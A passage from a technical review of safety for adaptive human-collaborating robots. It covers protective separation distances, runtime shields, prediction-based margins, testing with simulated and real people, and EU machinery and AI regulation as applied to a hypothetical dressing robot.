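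| Part of the calculation | Distance |
|---|---|
| Person walks while the robot reacts and stops: 1.6 × 0.4 | 0.64 m |
| Robot moves before braking: 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot moves while braking: ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m |
| Total | 1.09 m |

The robot must therefore begin stopping if the person comes within 1.09 metres, whether they trust the robot, want to take a tool from it or have not noticed it.

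With the same brakes, the required distance falls to 0.69 metres at half the speed and 0.36 metres when the robot is standing still. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses this relationship to calculate the highest safe speed from the current distance. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) uses a simpler rule, in which speed rises linearly from zero at the edge of a protective zone to normal at the edge of a larger warning zone.

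The slowdown from safety interventions can be moderate. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a factory robot recalculated its protective distance every 0.1 seconds, and production took 11% longer than it would have without any safety interventions.

The calculation assumes a maximum speed for the person. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the standard values as 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2 for a reaching hand. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) instead assumes 0.8 for a small workspace. Using that paper's other figures and assuming steady braking, the distance is about 0.35 metres at 0.8 metres per second and 0.53 metres at walking speed.

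Changes in the robot can also increase the distance it must keep from a person. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), weaker brakes, slower reactions and less certain sensing increase the required distance from about 1.90 to 2.86 metres. A person 2 metres away, who previously had 0.10 metres to spare, is then 0.86 metres too close. A self-adaptive robot could cause part of this change itself by picking up a heavier load, so a monitor has to check the braking and reaction times used to calculate the envelope. For a humanoid robot, the stopping time also depends on its balance and stride, and engineers can only estimate an upper limit from measurements.

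A dressing robot cannot keep a metre away from its user, so its envelope has to limit force or energy instead. For example, if a collision may transfer at most 0.2 joules and the combined effective mass of the robot and the body part is 2 kilograms, the robot may approach at no more than √(2 × 0.2 / 2), or about 0.45 metres per second. The 35-newton limit similarly restricts force while the robot pulls the sleeve.

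### Shielding a robot that learns

A shield enforces the envelope by checking each movement just before the robot makes it. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) describes SARA shield, which does this for robot arms. At each control step, SARA shield takes the planner's next short movement and adds a manoeuvre that would stop the arm completely. It then calculates everywhere the person could reach in that time, assuming a maximum speed for each body part.

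The robot makes a movement only if the arm cannot hit the person or would hit them with a safe amount of kinetic energy. Otherwise it follows the last manoeuvre that passed the check, which ends in a stop. The robot starts at rest and always has a verified way to stop, so by induction it remains safe indefinitely.

The proof does not depend on how the planner chose the movement. The robot can replace its planner, retrain it or learn a poor model of the user, and the shield will still block movements that fail the check. For this type of hazard, the guarantee still holds after the robot changes, without a new proof, as long as the arm can still stop as the shield assumes.

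Another way to enforce the rule is to build it into the controller. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) does this by predicting the smallest distance between person and robot while the robot stops. It assumes the person's acceleration stays constant during the stop and uses a fixed allowance to cover jerky movements. The guarantee could fail if someone moves more abruptly than the allowance covers.

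### Using predictions without relying on them

Predicting people's intentions can help a robot avoid the unnecessary stops that worst-case limits cause. If the robot expects a worker to walk to the door, for example, it can choose a route on the other side of the room. If the prediction is wrong, the robot loses time, but the shield still prevents a dangerous collision.

Confidence-aware prediction adds an estimate of how predictable the person currently is. Suppose the robot is initially 90% confident that the worker is predictable. A predictable worker has an 88% chance of moving towards the door at each step, compared with 50% for an unpredictable worker. After one step away from the door, Bayes' rule reduces the robot's confidence to 68%, and after a second to 34%. The designer could program the robot to ignore its prediction when confidence is below 50% and plan for any movement by the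 worker up to the maximum speed. Pagliarani and colleagues similarly recommend defining a fallback for when no action has a positive safety margin, and checking confidence estimates against observed accuracy.

Conformal prediction sets the size of the safety margin from past errors. Suppose engineers record 99 movements and measure how far each was from the robot's prediction. If the 95th smallest error is 0.15 metres, a circle of that radius around the next prediction will contain the person's position with at least 95% probability. The prediction model does not have to be correct, but the new movement has to be statistically similar to the recorded ones.

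*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* replaces the worst-case calculation of where the person could be with conformal prediction, which can greatly reduce the distance the robot must keep. In the earlier example, the person could walk 0.64 metres while the robot stopped. If the robot predicted that they would stay where they were, with a margin of 0.15 metres, the required distance would fall from 1.09 to 0.60 metres.

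But safety would then depend on the prediction. If the robot made ten predictions a second and each had a 5% chance of missing the person, it would miss about once every two seconds. Most misses would not cause a collision, but 95% coverage does not mean a 95% chance of a safe session. The recordings could also become unrepresentative as people got used to the robot and moved closer to it. To prevent serious injuries, it is probably better to use predictions to choose among movements that already satisfy the worst-case limits, even if this is slower.

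### Does an envelope make trust irrelevant to safety?

Guarantees against some hazards largely survive changes in the robot or the person. If the sensors and brakes work and workers stay below the assumed speed, the moving arm is no more likely to hit an overtrusting worker than a wary one. Engineers who can enforce such a limit don't need a trust model to prevent that collision.

An envelope does not protect people who rely on the robot for something other than avoiding contact. A robot can hand over the wrong medicine at a safe speed and with very little force. Some safety requirements do not involve distance or force. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, an exercise robot encourages a patient who has done too few repetitions, then asks what the patient wants. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.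 A patient who trusts the robot too much might keep exercising through pain because the robot has not told them to stop.

Stopping can also create a problem that a person has to solve. When the dressing robot pauses, the user may be unable to remove the half-fitted jacket. Suppose this happens in 5% of sessions. If a carer notices 90% of these pauses, the user is left stuck in 0.5% of sessions. If the carer assumes the robot will recover on its own and notices only half of them, the figure rises to 2.5%. The robot stays within its force limit every time, but nobody has taken responsibility for freeing the user.

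An envelope cannot ensure that a robot meets a requirement about trust itself, and may make such a requirement harder to meet. Frequent stops might convince one user that the robot is faulty and another that it will always protect her. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that people need to be able to anticipate what a robot will do, and recommend signals that show its intended contact and recovery early enough for people to respond.

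Trust can affect whether the envelope works. A worker who has seen the robot stop hundreds of times may start to rush past it. If the worker approaches at 2.5 metres per second, the required distance in the earlier example would be 1.45 metres, but the robot would still begin to stop at 1.09 metres. Engineers can record how fast people approach, without estimating their trust, and increase the distance if people often exceed the assumed speed.

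## What can testing with simulated and real people show?

Every guarantee so far depends on assumptions about people, such as how fast a worker walks towards a robot. Tests can check those assumptions, and can run the robot's real software instead of a simplified model of it. Simulated people make it practical to run thousands of tests, but they may not behave like real people. Tests with real people are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous.

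### One handover, three methods

In *A corroborative approach to verification and validation of human–robot teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2019) checked the same task with a model checker, a simulator and a real robot. When the results disagreed, they looked for the cause, corrected the models and repeated the checks. They call this corroborative verification and validation.

In the task, a humanoid torso called BERT 2 hands a part to someone assembling a table. The robot picks up the part, holds it out and says it is ready. The person replies, looks at the part and pulls gently. The robot lets go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the part, has a hand on it and is pulling. Together, these signals serve as a proxy for the person's intention to take the part.

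The main requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed in a factory, or 60% in a research laboratory. Others covered safety. For example, the robot must not let go before the person is ready, or close its hand when the person is too near.

The model checker analysed about 300 lines of code describing the robot and an attentive person, with each sensor assumed to be right 95% of the time. The simulator ran the robot's own control software with a simulated head and hand. Ten volunteers each did ten handovers with the real robot.

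| Method | First success rate | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | 100.0% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% (80 of 100) | 87.8% (439 of 500) |
| Real robot and volunteers | 88% (88 of 100) | not repeated |

The first disagreement arose because the simulated robot often dropped the part, while the model did not allow for drops. Both were wrong, since the real robot dropped it in 3 of 100 trials run without volunteers. The team gave the simulator more realistic weights, materials and joint limits.

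Tests with volunteers revealed two more causes of failure. In seven handovers, the volunteers pulled too gently for the pressure sensor to detect, and in three, the motion-tracking system lost track of the part. By trial and error, the team lowered the simulated person's minimum pull from 5 newtons to 1, until the simulated failures were about as common as the real ones.

When the team put the measured sensor errors into the formal model, it still gave a success rate of almost 100%. The model let each sensor take new readings until the robot timed out, so a single wrong reading hardly mattered. But the measured error rates were per handover, not per reading. Once the team allowed each sensor only one reading and added the other failures, the result was

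(91/98) × (95/98) × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.88

The first two factors are the success rates of the pressure and location sensors, and the third is the chance that the robot keeps its grip. The last factor accounts for a software crash that occurred in one of the 500 simulated runs and never with the volunteers.

### How much does the agreement prove?

The final figures agree closely because the team adjusted the model and the simulator to match the 100 real handovers. The agreement shows that the known causes of failure account for the observed success rate, but not that the model or the simulator could predict the rate for new people. Testing their predictions would require a second group of volunteers.

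The success rate is also less certain than the agreement suggests. If the 100 handovers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 80% to 93%. But volunteers varied from six to ten successes in ten handovers, and treating each volunteer as one observation widens the interval to roughly 78% to 98%. The robot clearly meets the 60% requirement. Webster and colleagues conclude that it fails the 95% requirement, but for a wider group of users that failure is likely rather than certain.

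The disagreements are probably more valuable than the final agreement. One exposed a mistake in how the team had formalised the requirement that the robot hand over the part when the person is ready. The robot failed to do so in 10 of 98 tests with volunteers but in none of 446 simulated tests. In the simulator's version of the requirement, "ready" meant that the sensors reported the person as ready, so a sensor error could never count as a failure.

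Each kind of test also missed things that another covered. The volunteers were always ready, so their trials never tested whether the robot would keep hold of the part when a person wasn't ready. The simulation tested this 53 times. The simulated hand never came within 10 centimetres of the robot, so only the trials with volunteers tested the speed limit within that distance. The formal model did not include distances or speeds.

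One open problem that Farrell and colleagues list is how to extend this approach beyond narrowly defined tasks. The handover was deliberately simple, and the model included neither the robot's adaptation nor the person's trust.

### Simulated people with beliefs and goals

A simulated person who acts at random rarely reaches a handover, because they must ask for a part, wait, reply, look and pull in the right order and in time. Coverage-driven testing addresses this by recording which parts of the software and which requirements the tests have exercised, then generating tests for the rest.

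*Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) uses software agents to play the person in a longer version of the table task. Each agent has beliefs about its situation, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has chosen), following Bratman's account of human reasoning. For example, an agent may believe that it needs two table legs or that it is bored, and its plans then determine what it does. A second step adds details such as how long the agent speaks and where it moves its head.

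There were 38 possible beliefs, which gives about 275 billion combinations. The team chose combinations by hand, at random, or with a learning program rewarded for exercising more of the agents' plans. They compared the resulting tests with random sequences of actions:

| How the team chose the tests | Tests | Sensors reported the person ready | Robot closed its hand too near the person |
|---|---|---|---|
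| Beliefs chosen by hand | 138 | 91 | 12 |
| Beliefs chosen at random | 100 | 7 | 10 |
| Beliefs chosen by learning | 134 | 24 | 11 |
| Random actions | 100 | 1 | 20 |

The agents were much better at reaching the handover, and the learning program removed the need to choose beliefs manually. But random actions exposed the dangerous hand movement most often, so using both agents and random actions seems sensible. *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (2016) found that agents achieved similar coverage to tests generated by a model checker, with less computation.

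Agents with beliefs could help test how a robot handles misplaced trust. A tester could give a simulated user the false belief that the dressing robot detects every snag, so that she waits when the sleeve gets tight instead of complaining. This would show how the robot responds to such a user, but not how many real users are like her. High coverage wouldn't show that either, because it measures only how much of the software the tests have exercised.

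### Searching for dangerous behaviour

Tests can also look for the behaviour most likely to cause an injury. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) simulates a worker who brings parts to a robot arm while a driverless vehicle takes the finished ones away. In each cycle the worker performs six actions, chosen from walking, waiting, picking up a part and putting it down. Only 266 of the 4,096 sequences are possible because, for example, the worker can't put down a part before picking one up.

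The program simulates the possible sequences and gives each moment a risk score:

- The score is 0 if the robot is moving too slowly to be dangerous, typically below 250 millimetres per second.
- If the robot is faster but not touching the worker, the score is e^(−d), where d is the distance between them.
- If a fast-moving robot hits the worker, the score is 1 plus the force of the collision divided by the permitted force.

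A score above 1.7 counts as a hazard, meaning a collision at more than 70% of the permitted force. The program starts with sequences close to the expected one, counting each added, skipped, replaced or swapped action as one error. For the riskiest sequences, it then varies the worker's walking speed and where they put the part, to see whether the risk can increase.

The team had deliberately built safety flaws into the system. With 500 simulation runs, the guided search found an average of 34 hazardous sequences and a random search found 26.7. With 300 runs, the two found about the same number (16.9 for the guided search and 17.2 for the random search), although the guided search's hazards were closer to the expected behaviour. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) describes a different method, in which a virtual person learns to provoke unsafe situations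 through rewards for high-risk behaviour.

Starting with tests near the expected behaviour makes sense if people usually make one mistake at a time. But a worker who trusts the robot too much may habitually skip both waits in each cycle. The program would count this as two errors and might test it late, although it could be the most common sequence in the factory. Recordings of experienced workers would provide a better order for the tests.

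Huck and colleagues stress that their search can find hazards but cannot prove that there are none. It can also miss hazards because the human model is too simple. For example, their simulated worker never strays from the normal walking path.

### Can language models stand in for people?

Language models could simulate people who talk, change their minds and answer questions about trust. *PACT* (2026) tests household robots with ten simulated people who have lasting personality traits and daily routines. An earlier validation of the method compared the simulated people's intentions with real people's over several days. *HRIBench* (2026), which tests robots against computer-generated human movements, found that current robot-control models struggle to collaborate, especially when the person intervenes. These simulations can expose a robot's weaknesses even if the simulated people are not entirely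 realistic.

Using simulated people to predict how real people will behave is riskier. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, which involved software agents rather than robots. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people, and objected less often when something went wrong. Many also gave more favourable ratings. A dressing robot tested on such users could seem safer and more trusted than it would be in practice.

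Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, studied reliance directly. They repeated an experiment in which people saw the beginning of an AI system's answer and decided whether to use the answer or look it up themselves. For college mathematics, the proportions who chose to use it were:

| How certain the answer sounded | People | Qwen 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi 3.5 |
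|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very certain | 90% | 5% | 10% | 95% |
| Moderately certain | 59% | 9% | 3% | 95% |
| Uncertain | 15% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

Even with larger models and a different way of asking, the best result was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. The same model was off by 8.3 points on the differences between subjects such as mathematics and law, while assuming no differences would have given an error of 4.6 points. These were open models from 2024. Current ones may do better, but engineers would have to show that they do.

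Simulated people can also respond to an adaptive system differently from real users. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) used 30 people and a simulated participant based on GPT-4o to test programs that learn a user's preferred writing style. The model showed signs of bias and a lack of depth that kept it from simulating people accurately.

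A digital twin is a simulation of a particular person, based on data about them. A twin would in principle suit a robot that dresses the same person every day, but *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that describing a person in more detail fails to make a language model faithful to that individual. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites large studies in which language models reproduced the direction of some experimental effects but could distort their size. Knowing the direction may be enough to choose which design to test first, but setting a safety limit requires knowing the size.

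Simulated answers can also change with the wording of the prompt or the order of the options, according to research cited in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026). *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking the models against human responses for every new application. For the dressing robot, this means still collecting at least some of the data from disabled users that the simulation was meant to replace.

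Simpler simulations of trust need the same checks. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, the least reliable robot succeeded in only 33.4% of tasks but ended up with the highest trust. This might be a real danger, but a fault in the model seems more likely. The simulation matched published ranges for only four of eight influences on trust. Its failures also reduced trust at most 0.55 times as much as successes increased it, compared with about 1.5 times in earlier research.

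### What do real people add?

Amirabdollahian, Dautenhahn and colleagues point out in *Can You Trust Your Robotic Assistant?* that simulation leaves out true human interaction, which user studies can supply. Only such studies can validate a requirement about trust, because designers or training data determine a simulated user's trust.

A high score on a trust questionnaire doesn't show that people's trust is calibrated to the robot's reliability. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), a study of 80 people, an attentive robot could gain people's trust even when it was wrong. A better test of calibration would be to give people versions of a robot with different known failure rates and measure whether they rely less on the worse ones. If people relied on every version equally, the robot would fail the test, however much they said they trusted it.

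Studies also need to last long enough to include repeated failures. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 90% of people were willing to let the robot try again after one failure, but only 63% after two. A single session is also too short to show the overtrust that may develop over months, and people may watch a robot more closely while it is new to them.

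The choice of participants also limits the results. Eight of the ten volunteers in the handover experiment had experience in robotics, and none had a disability that would affect the task. They practised until they had succeeded three times in a row, and were then told to try to succeed every time. This suited an experiment about typical use by people familiar with the robot, but the results provide little evidence about a frail person using the robot for the first time or a worker distracted by a phone.

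Overtrust is particularly hard to study ethically. To measure its effects near a real hazard, researchers would have to let someone trust the robot too much and then expose them to a failure. They can instead stage a fake emergency, introduce a harmless fault, or use a simulator such as the one in *Demonstrating HumanTHOR* (2024), which lets a real person work alongside a simulated robot. But people who know they can't be hurt may take more risks, or fewer if they feel watched.

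### How many failure-free interactions are enough?

Suppose engineers want to show that a robot fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 interactions. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent interactions without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5% when p is 0.001:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

The approximation n = 3/p gives 3,000 interactions for a limit of 1 in 1,000 and 30,000 for a limit of 1 in 10,000. At the 1 in 1,000 limit, a plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 interactions, and one that allows two needs about 6,300.

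Small studies therefore prove little about rare accidents, even when nothing goes wrong. The requirement that BERT 2 must not close its hand too near a person applied in 25 tests with volunteers, and the robot passed them all. At 95% confidence, its true failure rate could still be as high as 11%. The tests with simulated beliefs had exposed the same fault at a lower rate than that.

The calculation also requires the interactions to be independent, but repeated sessions with one person are not. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), people's trust before a robot's failure strongly predicted their trust afterwards, so earlier experience affects later behaviour. Users also differ physically. Suppose a dressing robot fails in 10% of sessions with the 5% of users who have an unusually stiff shoulder, and never with anyone else. Its average failure rate is then 0.5%, five times the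 limit.

| Trial of 3,000 sessions | Chance of seeing no failures |
|---|---|
| 3,000 users, one session each | about 3 in 10 million |
| 30 users, 100 sessions each | 21% |

The second trial could miss the problem because there is a 21% chance that none of the 30 users has a stiff shoulder (0.95³⁰). The engineers would need 59 users for a 95% chance of including at least one who does. Extra sessions with the same 30 users would not improve the chance of including one.

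### Which evidence survives an adaptation?

The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays the same. If the robot changes how it moves the sleeve after 3,000 sessions, those sessions are evidence about its old behaviour. If it changes after 2,000, the remaining 1,000 can show only that the new failure rate is below 0.3%. A robot that keeps learning might never behave the same way for long enough to complete the test.

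Engineers can keep some of the evidence if they can separate what changed from what did not. Suppose the dressing robot has a force cut-off that its learning cannot alter, and a session becomes dangerous only if the sleeve snags and the cut-off fails:

dangerous sessions = snag rate × chance that the cut-off fails in a snag

If 20% of the 3,000 sessions had a snag, the cut-off worked 600 times without a failure. By the 3/p rule, its failure rate is below 0.5%, so fewer than 0.1% of sessions are dangerous. If the robot then learns a faster route that causes snags in 30% of sessions, the evidence about the cut-off still applies, but the limit on dangerous sessions rises to 0.15%.

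The engineers need another 300 snags without a failure to get back to 0.1%. That would take about 1,000 sessions instead of 3,000, or they could produce the snags on a dummy arm. They would also have to measure the new snag rate and show that the new snags are like the old ones. If the faster route makes the force rise more suddenly, the old tests provide little evidence about whether the cut-off can react in time.

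Engineers can also reuse some evidence from recorded sessions by running the new software on the old sensor data and comparing its commands with the original ones. If the commands are identical throughout a session, the session's outcome is still evidence about the new software. If they differ, the recording stops being evidence from the first different command onward, because the user would have reacted to that command instead.

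Another option is to test the most dangerous setting the robot can choose. For example, 3,000 sessions at its highest speed would cover every lower speed, provided that slower movement is never riskier. This assumption is reasonable for collision force but less so for human attention, because people may stop watching a slow robot.

Evidence about how well users catch the robot's faults is the hardest to reuse after an update. An update that makes the robot more reliable can make its user less watchful, as in the invented example of uncaught faults, and neither old recordings nor tests on a dummy arm would reveal that change. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues argue in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) that systems whose functions change during use need assessment that continues after deployment. For the dressing robot, this could include occasionally offering the wrong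 jacket, with the user's prior consent, to see whether she still notices.

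## How are such robots approved for use?

No single authority approves robots. Usually the manufacturer declares its own robot safe, and outsiders examine the design only if it belongs to a listed category or something goes wrong. The rules cover force, speed and stopping in detail, but contain little about trust or intention.

### Who approves what?

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It makes the manufacturer responsible for a risk assessment, which identifies hazards and estimates how likely and severe injuries would be. The manufacturer must remove hazards by design where it can, add protective measures where it can't, and warn users about the remaining risks. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark.

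For some listed categories, the manufacturer must also bring in a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. After the sale, market surveillance authorities can order a correction or a recall, even for a product that meets every requirement but still presents a risk.

A factory robot goes through two more assessments. An integrator adds a gripper and sensors to the arm and assesses the finished installation, and the employer assesses the work that people do around it. The arm's paperwork is little evidence that the installation is safe, because the same arm can be harmless holding a foam block and dangerous holding a knife. EVSINT, a robot vendor, warns that a non-compliant installation invalidates the CE marking of the whole workcell, even if the robot itself complies.

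In a private home, usually nobody does the integrator's job, so the manufacturer of a dressing robot would have to foresee the bedrooms, chairs and carers the robot might be used with. If the manufacturer markets the robot as compensating for a disability, it may also count as a medical device, which brings in different rules and regulators. Laboratory prototypes are mostly exempt from these requirements, because the Machinery Regulation excludes machines built for temporary research use in laboratories.

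The European Commission can add categories to the list, partly on the basis of accident data. Its draft minutes, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), describe a study of accidents with high-risk machinery. The study covers mainly accidents at work, because the database that includes other accidents had an incompatible structure, so it might miss a robot that hurt people at home.

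In the United States, no federal agency approves industrial robots before sale. The workplace safety regulator, OSHA, has no standard specifically for robots, but can penalise employers who leave workers exposed to recognised hazards. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), however, reviews many medical robots before they reach the market.

### Which standards apply?

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 of the 2025 edition covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the finished application. The US standard ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 adopts both parts.

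Part 2 now includes rules on close collaboration that used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. These include limits on how hard a robot may press on different parts of the body. The limits draw on a study of 100 healthy adults that measured when pressing on each of 29 points on the body began to hurt. For an upper arm trapped by the robot, ISO/TS 15066 allowed up to 150 newtons and set a separate limit on pressure.

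That is more than four times the dressing robot's limit of 35 newtons. The two limits concern different injuries, one from squeezing a healthy arm and the other from pulling a sleeve over a stiff shoulder. A robot could therefore meet the industrial force limit and still be much too rough for dressing.

ISO 10218 does not apply to a dressing robot. EVS (2025), the Estonian standards body, lists service robots and consumer products among Part 1's exclusions. CEN's *EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the European version of Part 2, excludes places where the public or non-working adults have access.

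The closest standard is ISO 13482 (2014), which covers personal care robots. It describes three types: mobile servants, physical assistants such as powered exoskeletons, and robots that carry people. A fixed arm that dresses someone does not clearly fit any of them, and the standard excludes medical devices. It does include relevant hazards, such as mental stress, people's lack of awareness of the robot, and wrong decisions by the robot. ISO has been working on a revision that would cover service robots more generally.

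Humanoids raise a problem that neither standard was written to address. Cutting the power to a fixed arm usually makes it safe, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone. The Machinery Regulation allows a machine to keep its motors powered after an operational stop if the control system monitors the stopped state, which would suit a robot that has to balance. An emergency stop must also avoid creating new risks. ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology.

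Standards are voluntary, but some have legal weight in Europe. If the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. IBF Solutions, a firm that sells machinery-safety software, reports that ISO 10218:2025 gained this status on 7 September 2026. However, the citation was under the old directive, which expires four and a half months later.

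CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025) also maps its clauses to the old directive. The European Commission would have to cite the standard again for it to have the same effect under the new Regulation. In April 2026, about 670 older standards were under review for this purpose, and the Commission planned to restrict the citation of any that did not cover new requirements, such as those on AI.

### How does the Machinery Regulation limit adaptation?

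The Machinery Regulation has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", a phrase it does not define. A notified body must assess any such system that uses machine learning to ensure a safety function. A safety function reduces a risk, and its failure could increase that risk.

A robot's trust estimator probably has no safety function if the estimate only affects how much the robot explains. It probably does have one if the robot uses the estimate to slow down and protect a worker who seems to trust it too much. In that case, an estimator that keeps learning after the sale would need a notified body's assessment, but it is less clear whether one that learned everything before the sale would count as "self-evolving".

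Manufacturers can avoid this assessment by keeping machine learning out of the safety functions, for instance by using a fixed force cut-off. This is usually good engineering, but it means no outsider has to examine the learned parts. Even when a notified body is involved, its mandatory assessment covers only the machine's self-evolving safety systems.

The Regulation also limits what any adaptation may do:

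- The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that it can foresee from the machine's intended evolution.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning.
- The control system must keep a self-evolving machine within its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

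A dressing robot could therefore learn a better path for the sleeve but could not raise its own force limit if that might hurt someone. The limit on movement space helps less here than in a factory, because the space has to include the user's body.

The ban on hazardous changes is harder to apply when people adapt too. Taken literally, the ban might cover an improvement the robot learned by itself if the improvement made the user less watchful, as the update did in the earlier invented example. But an assessor would probably examine only the machine and find fewer faults.

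Software-based safety systems for self-evolving machines must record data on their decisions. This data must remain available for a year, and records of safety software versions for five years. The decision data could show an investigator that the dressing robot paused, but not necessarily whether a carer noticed.

### Has Europe postponed the rules?

The rules on self-evolving safety functions still apply from 20 January 2027. In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), manufacturers' associations asked the Commission to delay the mandatory third-party assessment until at least 24 months after its official guide had settled what the rules meant. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, opposed the delay.

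According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, the associations dropped their request about AI in early 2026 without giving reasons, but still wanted a delay for cybersecurity. In April, the European Commission said it foresaw no delay to the cybersecurity rules either. The Commission's guide was still a draft then, and will not be binding when it is published. Interempresas' *Almacenes automáticos y Reglamento (UE) 2023/1230*, a trade article from November 2026, still gives the January date.

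Under the EU's original AI Act, a machine with high-risk AI would have had to satisfy both the Act and the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026 the EU adopted amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that remove most of the Act's direct requirements for such machines. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. This change came at short notice and had long been contentious, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German occupational safety body.

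The new AI requirements could take effect about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation. The existing rules on self-evolving behaviour apply in the meantime. Until machinery standards for high-risk AI are available, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the corresponding requirements.

### What do the rules require about trust and intention?

None of these rules sets a threshold for trust or an accuracy requirement for estimating intention. Some of them deal with related matters:

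| Rule | Trust | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 contact limits | Nothing: the limits are the same whatever the worker believes | Nothing |
| ISO 13482 | Nothing direct, but mental stress is a hazard | Nothing direct, but wrong decisions by the robot are a hazard |
| Machinery Regulation | Foreseeable misuse, psychological stress, explaining planned actions | Responding adequately to speech, gestures and expressions |
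| AI Act on human oversight | Awareness of over-reliance | Nothing |
| AI Act on emotion recognition | Nothing direct | Covers systems that infer intentions from biometric data |

The European Union's machinery rules can cover overtrust as "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes unintended uses that result from "readily predictable human behaviour". After the evacuation experiments, a manufacturer would struggle to argue that overtrust was unpredictable. Under the Regulation, designers should also avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. This counts against any design that stays safe only if the user keeps catching the robot's faults.

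Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must explain what it is going to do and why in a way that operators can understand. A dressing robot might say that it is trying a wider path because the sleeve caught on the user's elbow. This could help her anticipate the movement, but a clear explanation from an unreliable robot might also make her trust it more than she should.

The Regulation requires manufacturers to minimise the psychological stress that operators face. A user who controls the dressing robot herself is an operator, but if a carer controls it, the user may count only as an "exposed person". A separate rule on moving parts covers stress from interacting with a machine and is not limited to operators. Neither rule specifies how to measure stress or how much is acceptable.

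The AI Act comes closest to naming overtrust. Its article on human oversight requires that overseers be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The new machinery requirements must reflect this article, among others, so machinery law may include something similar by August 2028. Awareness is a weak requirement, though, and a manufacturer might try to meet it with a warning in the manual.

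The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes systems that infer people's intentions from biometric data. A robot that infers from a user's face or movements that she wants to withdraw her arm might qualify, while one that waits for a typed request would not. Emotion recognition is on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, for which the main requirements apply from 2 December 2027. The exemption for machinery may not cover such systems, since it concerns AI that is high-risk because of its role in a product's safety.

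### An assurance case for the dressing robot

A manufacturer that cannot simply follow a standard can justify its robot with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers often draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on inspection drones for underground mines that used explicit safety cases. The project focused on showing that a drone could retrace its path and land safely after a failure such as a lost signal.

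For the dressing robot, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe for adults with limited arm movement, at home, with a carer within call. Part of the argument could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops pulling above 35 newtons, whatever it has learned | Proof of the cut-off's code and tests on a dummy arm | The force sensor may drift |
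| A pull of 35 newtons does not injure the intended users | Measurements with elderly and disabled people | The current limit comes from healthy volunteers |
| The user is stuck half-dressed without help in at most 1% of sessions | The rate of pauses and how often carers respond | Carers may come to assume that the robot will recover |

The last claim depends on trust. Suppose, as before, that the robot pauses and needs help in 5% of sessions. Carers must then notice at least 80% of the pauses to keep the figure at or below 1%. If wary carers notice 95% and highly trusting ones notice 70%, the average is at least 80% as long as no more than 60% of carers are highly trusting.

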